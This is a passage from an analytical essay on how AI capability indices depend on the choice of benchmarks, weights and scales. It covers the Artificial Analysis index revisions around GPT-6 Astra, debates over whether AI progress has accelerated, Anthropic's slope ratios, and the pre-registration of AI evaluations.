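| 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 30 percentage points | 63% |

Two reasonable people might easily disagree about the weights by seven percentage points, and a shift of that size changed the leader almost one time in five. With shifts of 14 points, 23 different models ranked first in at least one draw. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, so its overall rank would have been a poor reason to choose it for mathematics.

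Removing a benchmark could have a similar effect. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks, though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. MMLU-Pro had looked like the safest benchmark to drop because it ranked models almost exactly as BBH did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which overlap little with one another, only five of the original top ten stayed there.

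They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Across all the ways to keep four of the six benchmarks, the new ranking's Kendall correlation with the full one ranged from 0.764 to 0.943, where 1 means an identical order. Dropping a test means giving it a weight of zero, so the two choices are not entirely separate. But people who would argue over whether coding should count for 20% or 25% often accept the list of tests without comment.

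BBH and MMLU-Pro made up a third of the index but measured nearly the same thing. Sha and Zhao measure this kind of overlap by calculating how many independent directions the scores vary in. The result would be 1 if all six tests ranked models identically and 6 if they varied independently and equally. For the whole leaderboard it was 1.7.

Weights matter less when tests overlap heavily, but the overlap was weaker among the best models. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500. The figure fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the table and rose again to 2.52 at the top. They suggest that developers at the top had trained their models for different strengths, some for reasoning and others for following instructions or for knowledge. If the same holds for today's leading models, the weights matter most at the top of the ranking, which is the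 part people argue about.

The correlation between two tests also limits how well one number can represent both. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, no weighted sum of them with positive weights can have a correlation higher than √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For BBH and MMLU-Pro the limit is 0.99, so combining them loses almost nothing. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, and the limit was 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the same two tests had a positive correlation of about 0.5, largely because the full set had a different mix of model sizes and larger models tend to do better on both. An index can therefore be a fair guide for comparing small models with large ones but a poor guide for comparing models of similar size.

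The exact percentages probably do not carry over to the newest models. The leaderboard included many variants of the same few models, whose scores were close together near the top, so one could easily overtake another. An index of a dozen leading models has fewer candidates for first place, though its leader can still change, as it did in September 2026.

### Three versions in one week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes the launch note from Artificial Analysis, which gave the model 61 on the Intelligence Index. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score. Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by five points and also scored below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It was two points below Claude Opus 5, which had scored 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 of the index, the version still in use at Astra's launch.

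The firm published version 4.2 on 4 September. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second and four points ahead of Sol. By 9 September, under version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 were level and Astra was six points ahead of Sol:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | above Astra | 48 | – |
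| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

All the scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell least. Opus 5 went from two points ahead of Astra to two points behind it, though neither model had changed.

The firm's lists of weights show how much of the index moved. The table gives each component's weight in percent, starting with the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) set in June and kept for version 4.1.1:

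| Component | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench (version 4.0 from index 4.3) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 𝜏³-Banking (conversations in banking) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in 5.0) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
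| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| CritPt (hard subset of version 2 in 5.0) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |

Version 4.2 moved 34% of the total weight from one component to another. Version 4.3 replaced the tests behind another 15%. By the end of October, less than two months after Astra's launch, the firm had removed, replaced or upgraded every component of the index it had first used to score the model.

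Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, compared with 26.2% for Fable 5.1 and 28.2% for Sol, so adding that test at a weight of 10% gave Astra 0.7 index points over Fable 5.1 and 0.5 over Sol. Astra also led Sol by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, worth about 0.6 index points under the firm's published conversion. The upgrade to Terminal-Bench 4.0 produced a larger gap. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new version, which accounts for 1.9 of the six points between them under version 4.3 of the index.

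The reduced weights also helped Astra. GDPval-AA had been the largest component, and it was the one on which Astra did worse than Sol. Halving its weight halved the effect of that weakness on Astra's score, and version 5 removed the test.

Artificial Analysis cited saturation, the speed of progress and the risk that developers would train for public tests as reasons for the changes. It wrote that the changes came from version 5, which it had been planning for months, and that eight months had passed since version 4. It also corrected some plain errors. SciCode's grader had stopped programs after 60 seconds and so failed code that was correct but slow, and the firm raised the limit to 300 seconds. When it announced version 4.3, the firm added that each change in the two updates "stands on its own merits".

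Some users objected to the timing. They pointed out that the revision helped OpenAI, and said it would have looked better before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra. They believed the firm had acted because its index put Astra level with Sol, when most people who had tried both thought Astra was clearly better. Several of these critics agreed that the old result was wrong, but they objected that an index revised only after surprising results will drift towards what people already believe. One suggested updating the index on a fixed schedule, a rule that pre-registration can impose.

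There is some evidence for both sides. A firm that only wanted to help OpenAI would be unlikely to have given the largest new weight, 15%, to AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took the first two places. All three tests added in September also stayed in version 5, as one would expect if the firm had already planned to use them. However, GPQA Diamond had not become saturated that week, and it carried only 6% of the weight. The larger shifts came from cutting GDPval-AA, 𝜏³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, and making room for new tests does not determine which old ones should lose weight or how much.

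The critics' argument also does not depend on the firm's motives. If Astra had scored 66 at launch, as many people expected, the firm might well have waited until October and kept the old weights for another two months. A dated list of the planned changes, published before the launch, would have answered much of the critics' argument.

### Open-weight models under version 5

Version 5, published on 28 October, had a larger effect on the gap between open-weight and closed models. According to IT之家, the strongest open-weight model was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. Under version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

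Even the 12-point figure depends on whether Kimi counts as an open-weight model. Its developer, Moonshot, had promised to release the full weights by 4 November but had not yet done so. Among models whose weights people could already download, the best were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each, which made the gap 26 points. A writer could have correctly reported either figure that day.

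IT之家 attributes the wider gap to two changes in the index. The share with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%, and the new version gave more weight to practical, multi-step tasks. On this account, open-weight models lost points that their developers had gained by optimising for public questions, although the models themselves had not become worse.

The scores on individual tests do not fit this very well. IT之家 reports that the gap was widest on two tests, both of which Artificial Analysis lists as public. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, which at a weight of 10% accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Kimi 25.5%, and Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench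 4.0, which is public.

Optimisation for public tests may still explain part of the gap, since developers have had less time to prepare for a new test, whether or not its questions are secret. Another possibility is that open-weight models are weaker at science and expert knowledge, and that version 5 tests both more heavily. The firm changed the tests, the weights and the share of private questions at the same time, so the overall scores cannot be used to separate these explanations.

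The gap had started to grow before version 5. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model, scored 42 in June and 26 under version 4.3, while Claude Fable 5 went from 60 to 50. The gap between the two grew from 18 points to 24, and MiMo's score fell from 70% of Fable's to 52%, only because the tests had become harder.

### Testing whether a lead survives

The standard remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the index under other choices of tests and weights. The OECD handbook on composite indicators, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes it as a step in building an index. Sensitivity analysis can show how much the result depends on the weights, but not which weights are right.

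The effect of the weights can be calculated by hand. Since the gap between two models is a weighted sum, it is largest and smallest when the weights are at the ends of their allowed range. For example, an index might have four categories weighted at 25% each, with model A leading model B by 6 and 2 points in two of them and trailing by 1 and 5 in the others. A then leads by 0.5 points overall. If each weight can vary between 15% and 35%, A's lead is largest, at 1.9 points, with 35% on each category it wins and 15% on each it loses. Reversing those weights puts B ahead by 0.9 points. Since either model can lead within the allowed range, the index does not separate them.

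If A's differences were instead 9, 5, 2 and −4, it would lead by 3 points under equal weights and by 1.4 under the least favorable weights in the range. It would then be fair to say that A leads, and a critic would have to argue for weights outside that range or for different tests.

Other choices take more work to check. To check the list of tests, a builder can leave out each one in turn, as Sha and Zhao did with MMLU-Pro, and can swap in alternatives. This should be fairly easy for Artificial Analysis, because it already runs many tests outside the index, including a newer version of GDPval-AA and two tests of health advice. It could publish the ranking with some of these included. Where several choices interact, the builder can calculate the ranking under every combination or, if there are too many, a random sample. Comparing the results shows which choice affects the ranking most.

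Changing how a test is run can matter as much as changing its weight. Willison notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a recent version of the abstract puzzle test, with an OpenAI scaffold that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. With the test's default scaffold, it scored 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 is not part of the Intelligence Index, but if it had a weight of 10%, the choice of scaffold would change Astra's index score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between first and third place under version 4.3.

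A sensitivity analysis also involves judgement. In Sha and Zhao's analysis, the leader changed in 12% or 63% of draws, depending on how far the weights could vary. An analyst can therefore make a ranking look fragile by allowing extreme weights, or solid by allowing hardly any variation, and so has to explain why the chosen range is reasonable. The analysis also covers only the options the analyst includes. If none of the available tests measures a skill, reweighting them can't show how the models compare on it.

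A sensitivity analysis can't replace an ordinary margin of error, which measures how much a score would vary if the same tests were run again. The firm estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.2 of its index, based on repeated runs on certain models. A small margin of error can make a ranking look much more certain than it is. Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra was far outside the interval, but the lead disappeared six days later because the tests and weights had changed.

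A short, honest paragraph about the September result would have been more useful than a headline that names a winner. The writer could have said that Fable 5.1 and Astra were level at 53 under version 4.3, that Fable 5.1 did better on long office projects and scientific programming, and that Astra did better on command-line tasks and office workflows. The writer could also have noted that a modest change in the weights would put either model first, and that Fable 5.1 had led by five points under the version in use the week before. Cost would also help a buyer decide, since Astra averaged $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 averaged $7.63.

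Such a report should also include the effort setting. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first under version 5.0.1, but only at its highest effort setting. thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models were tied at 62 at the next setting down.

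## Stated assumptions and the question of whether progress has sped up

An index that puts models in the right order is enough to rank them, but showing that progress has sped up also requires the distances between them to be right. Those distances depend on assumptions that readers of a chart rarely see. One proposal is that whoever publishes a result should state and defend the assumptions behind it.

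### Declaring and defending assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this proposal for safety tests. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators usually give it safer stand-in tasks, and if it fails them, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. The paper identifies three assumptions behind that conclusion: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the stand-in task can't do the dangerous one, and the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

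They list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to notice them and stop before a dangerous ability emerges. A sudden speed-up could make that assumption false, which is one reason regulators care whether progress is accelerating.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish each assumption with a justification, that outside experts review the list, and that regulators halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think evaluators might be able to justify the three assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can try to match what a human attacker knows. They see no way at present to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm in ways no person would think of.

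The proposal does not settle who decides whether a justification is good enough, but publishing the list costs little, and an index-builder could do the same. Some of the assumptions behind an index are claims that data can test. Others are conventions, such as setting GPT-5 at 150, and no evidence could show that a convention is false. A builder can only explain why it is useful and show what happens under a different one. A claim of acceleration needs both kinds:

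| Assumption | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress belongs on a raw scale, or on a logarithmic one | Convention | Repeat the analysis on the other scale |
| The chosen models represent the frontier | Convention | Repeat it with another set of models |
| One unit means the same at every level | Partly testable | Compare the curves of different benchmarks |
| Newer tests do not favour newer models | Partly testable | Refit the index using only older tests |
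| The trend bends at a certain date | Testable | See whether a bent line predicts later models better than a straight one |

### Steady growth and acceleration in the same data

Suppose that the longest task a model can complete doubles every six months:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gain in hours | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
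| Number of doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain in doublings | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Progress is accelerating on the raw scale, since the last six months added 16 times as many hours as the first six, but it is steady on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings. A series of 10, 20, 30 and 40, by contrast, is steady on a raw scale but slows down on a logarithmic one, because the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%.

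The general rule follows from calculus. Let C be capability on one scale, let f convert it to another, and let t be time. Then:

rate on the new scale = f′(C) × dC/dt

curvature on the new scale = f″(C) × (dC/dt)² + f′(C) × d²C/dt²

If C grows linearly, the last term is zero, and the new chart curves upwards wherever f does. Changing the scale can therefore create or remove a gradual acceleration.

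A sudden acceleration is harder to remove by rescaling. If dC/dt doubles overnight and the rescaling f is smooth, the rate on the new scale doubles too, because f′(C) is the same just before and just after. Raw and logarithmic charts of the same measure therefore both show a sharp break, at least at the moment it happens. In practice, record-setting models arrive weeks or months apart, so it can be hard to distinguish a sharp break from a gentle curve.

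### The argument over the vertical axis

The choice of scale matters most for METR's time horizon. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of four minutes succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take people four minutes.

Horizons have grown so fast that all but the latest models appear near zero on a linear scale, so researchers often plot them on a logarithmic scale. Acceleration on that scale means the horizon takes less time to double. Epoch AI found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes ten weeks later.

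In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis used those two models to argue against reading charts of AI progress literally. On a raw scale, the step between them was 426 minutes, more than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the raw horizon, ten weeks of work would have achieved more than all earlier AI research, which Lewis finds absurd. On a logarithmic scale, the step was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

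Measuring the pace of progress requires an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A test score reflects how well a model answers certain questions, which is only loosely related to the abilities people care about. A better model will still usually score higher, so scores rank models fairly reliably, but a given gap in scores could correspond to almost any difference in ability.

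The distances on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that links capability to scores. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well. He thinks the choice between them matters fairly little, because the overall picture would be much the same. He is more doubtful that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. The ECI treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the test is about chess or chemistry. Without that assumption, the data establish only the order of the models.

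Some readers replied that this was true but not very damaging. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Lewis prefers revenue to most other measures because its meaning is concrete. The same reader agreed that revenue is a fairly good measure, and added that on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

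Another reader argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one and an exponential curve on the other do not conflict. Lewis had made much the same point, but he concluded from it that neither chart could show the true shape of progress. A third reader compared the problem to measuring temperature. Thermometers that work on different principles can agree at the two points where they are calibrated and disagree elsewhere, yet scientists still arrived at a scale that everyone uses. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but points out that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

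Those who replied accept that the axis is largely a convention but defend it as useful. That defence is strongest when a scale predicts something outside itself. The ECI does this to some extent, because it predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons well. This suggests that the two measures roughly agree on the distances between models as well as their order, though they could agree because they share a flaw.

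### Epoch's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines whether progress has sped up by comparing trends in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2.

They fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. A third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen gradually: a straight line with a logarithmic correction, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

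A flexible curve can fit past data by following the noise, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not seen. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later models' scores. Then they added one observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance.

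They also repeated the analysis with different sets of models. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in values for the days between records, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in each case.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On each measure, however, several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had settled at a new steady pace or was still accelerating. The difference matters a great deal for anyone planning several years ahead.

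On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, and the researchers suggest that recent training has not focused on such conditions. They had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a break in the trend.

The finding that three of the four measures accelerated is probably weaker evidence than it sounds. The ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and all three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models for them, and Epoch warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The researchers also chose their list of curves after reasoning models were already known to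 be a success, and testing on held-back data can't correct for this hindsight.

The date of the break depends on the method too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for non-reasoning models, which rose by 6 points a year, and reasoning models, which rose by 14.

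The one-off jump probably explains the difference in dates. When the first reasoning models appeared, the new line was already about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross around February 2024. A method that draws an unbroken line with one bend will therefore tend to put the bend before reasoning models existed.

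### Whether the models or the tests changed

A sharp break in a trend remains under any smooth change of scale, but a break in the scale can also create one in the trend. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the skills these models are best at. These benchmarks may have weighted the index towards those skills and made steady progress look as if it had sped up.

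Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separated models more sharply than earlier ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's task set has a similar break between two groups of tasks. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer programming tasks from another collection. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the longer ones. The two measures may therefore show the same acceleration because they share this flaw.

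Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests might really separate models better, in which case the statistical model would account for their steeper slopes and estimate capability correctly. One reader suggested checking this by refitting the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Lewis expected the speed-up to remain, perhaps slightly reduced, and said he would not take that as proof that it was real. He would see its disappearance as much stronger evidence against a real speed-up.

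The speed-up also has a plausible cause outside the tests. Tillman (2026), in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, attributes it mainly to test-time scaling, or spending more computing power while a model works on an answer. If that is right, the improvement is real but costs money each time someone uses it. Because the ECI does not account for cost, a chart of what models can do for a fixed price might show a different bend.

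### The slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for acceleration in its own models. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The card introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. To build it, Anthropic applied Epoch's method to data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI points are not directly comparable with ECI points, because Anthropic's data and the public data have few tests and models in common.

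Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up its research. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years of it into one. The company plotted only the Claude models that had set a new company record, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted a line on each side. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one, and repeated this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview:

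| Breakpoint | Release | Earlier slope (AECI points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The system card's text gives the range as 1.86 to 4.3, and the legend of its chart lists the individual slopes. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, transcribes that legend.

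The earlier slope hardly depends on the breakpoint, but the later one more than doubles when the breakpoint moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, Mythos Preview is the only newer model, and it came two months later. Over such a short period, an error of one point in its score changes the yearly slope by about six points. The error could easily be larger than one point, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

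The choice of breakpoint also determines whether the ratio is above or below 2, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic did not treat a high ratio as proof that it had crossed the threshold, since the policy concerns acceleration caused by AI. But readers could easily conclude that the bend was borderline if they saw only the first two ratios, and would think it was dramatic if they saw only the third.

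To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also removed whole families of tests and groups of models and found the ratio relatively stable. To see whether every new model looks like a break at first, it refitted the index using only the data available at each past release. Anthropic still named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Random subsets cannot measure that uncertainty fully, because they all come from the same collection.

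*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, expresses the same results as time. Its title matches the steepest slope, since two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal about eight and a half months of ordinary progress. Anthropic later gave a less dramatic figure of 5.8 points above the old trend for Mythos Preview. That calculation put the old rate at 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. The five-month figure is probably the better summary because it does not turn one model's result into a yearly rate.

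Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, was only one point above the old trend. It did not set a record, so it did not affect the ratios, but its result was no evidence that every new Claude model would be as far ahead as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

The choice of models also matters, because one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's public scores, which do not include Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, or about 22 points a year. But Anthropic had been three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025, and Fable 5 took the lead, so Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points while the record for all companies rose by 12.5. Epoch's straight line for reasoning models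 still fitted the field as a whole well.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. The people behind the main advances told Anthropic in interviews that AI had not helped them much. The slope reflected help from earlier models and did not measure what Mythos Preview would contribute. Several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own turned out to be overstated. Finally, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculated that its overall progress had less than doubled. It said the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double progress.

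The last reason is useful because other people can check it. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, and output must rise 40-fold to double the rate of progress, then a fourfold rise in output speeds progress up by about 30%. Anyone who thinks computing power is less of a bottleneck can use a different exponent. The interviews are more direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could say least about them in public because the research details are sensitive. It told outside reviewers more.

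### Results up to November 2026

By November, METR had concluded that Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. That estimate is close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

The ECI also rose faster than expected. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to record-setting reasoning models up to June, which predicted a score of about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for it, six points above the line and about five months ahead of it. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, had also been above the line, with a score of 169. Later in November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

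These results may be the start of a second acceleration. However, Fable 5.2 was only at the edge of the interval, and a new model has about a one in twenty chance of landing above the interval even if the trend has not changed. The size of the lead could also shift as Epoch adds data.

Stating the assumptions has narrowed this dispute but not ended it. Lewis and the people who build the metrics largely agree that the units are a matter of convention, and he expects the 2024 speed-up to remain after a refit on older tests. The open questions are whether the new tests exaggerated that speed-up, whether it extends beyond mathematics and programming, and how much of the recent progress is due to AI. Anthropic was open about its breakpoints and its doubts about benchmark selection, but it chose both the benchmarks and the method itself, so a reader who would have chosen differently has no reason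 to accept its ratios.

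## What pre-registration fixes and what it leaves open

Stating the assumptions behind an index shows readers which choices led to the result, but not how many others the builder tried first. Pre-registration can provide much of that missing information, because readers can compare the builder's dated plan with the final report.

### From drug trials to psychology

Pre-registration first became routine in medicine. Drug developers have a strong incentive to show that their products work, and *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes how these developers often buried or played down evidence that a drug was ineffective or had side effects. The United States opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and it now has over half a million entries. Most countries require the people running a trial to register their methods and analysis plan before they start.

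Psychologists later adopted pre-registration, after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated a set of published psychology experiments. Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one, and the effects were about half as large. Researchers had been free to decide, after seeing the data, which participants to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report, and this freedom explained more of the failures than fraud did.

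In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect data. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers use the format for riskier hypotheses. The journal's review and promise to publish may also matter more than a dated record of the plan, since a 2024 study by van den Akker and colleagues found no fewer positive results in registered psychology studies than in unregistered ones.

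### Why the number of attempts matters

By the usual standard, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of a false positive. If someone runs 20 such tests and they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A researcher who runs 20 tests and reports only the one that worked presents a 64% chance of a false positive as if it were 5%. Registering a single analysis brings the chance back to 5%. The researcher can also register all 20 and apply a threshold of 0.25% to each, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true figure without registration is often lower than 64%, but it still rises with every attempt.

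Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a model's benchmark score. Suppose the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. Reporting the best of five runs adds about 2.3 points on average, and the best of ten adds about 3.1. If a rival's score comes from one run, the first model can gain a lead without being any better.

AI tests involve many choices that experiments on people do not. Vaccaro lists more than 30, and these six matter most for benchmarks:

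| Choice | How it can change a result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Small changes in wording or layout can shift the answers a good deal |
| Model version | A provider can update a model without changing its name |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, affects their content and how often the model refuses |
| Retries | Rerunning failed or refused answers can raise the score |
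| Scaffold | Tools, memory and limits on length affect which strategies the model can use |
| Grader | An AI judge can have biases of its own, and its verdicts can change with its version |

Each choice in designing and analysing an experiment multiplies the number of possible versions of it. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 combinations. On the scale used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1.

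A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented their agreement as a robustness check. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, since each combination used one of each. But someone reading about a single combination could not know that most of the others gave different results.

Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that this makes pre-registration pointless, because advance commitments got their value from the high cost of traditional experiments. Vaccaro disagrees, arguing that people search more when searching is cheap, and nobody else sees them do it. Medical researchers already register systematic reviews of published studies, even though anyone can reanalyse the literature at almost no cost.

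### Three sets of instructions

PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases:

1. The team states why it is running the evaluation, what it wants to measure and what would count as success.
2. It chooses its methods, justifies them and specifies the analysis.
3. It writes a project plan, circulates it for comment and registers everything decided so far.
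4. It runs pilot tests, collects the full data and cleans them, recording any change to the plan.
5. It carries out the planned analysis, estimates the uncertainty and looks into unexpected patterns.
6. It draws conclusions and completes the registration with a final report that explains every deviation.

The registration can be public or private. A private record helps a team stick to its own plan, but outsiders can check it only if the team later shares it. Carro and colleagues prefer early public feedback because it makes it harder to register a study that is already finished. A team that has secretly collected its data cannot make even a small design change that a reviewer asks for.

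Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case. Since the existing studies predate the protocol, these examples cannot show whether it would have changed anyone's behaviour. They also consider the protocol a poor fit for very short timelines and for routine tests with settled methods. A firm that scores each new model on launch day is doing routine work on a very short timeline, so it would make more sense to register the index once, and then each revision, than to register every model it tests.

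Vaccaro's template is narrower and more detailed. It is for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but most of it would suit a benchmark. Researchers record the exact model version, every sampling setting, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of each prompt. If an AI judge grades the answers, they also record its version and instructions. They state the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will treat refusals and garbled answers. Finally, they confirm they have not started collecting data.

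Two further requirements deal with hidden searching. Researchers must disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. If they plan to check a result on several models or prompts, they must also list all of them in advance and report the results for all of them. A result that holds on all three registered models is much stronger evidence than one that holds on three out of six when the researcher leaves out the failures.

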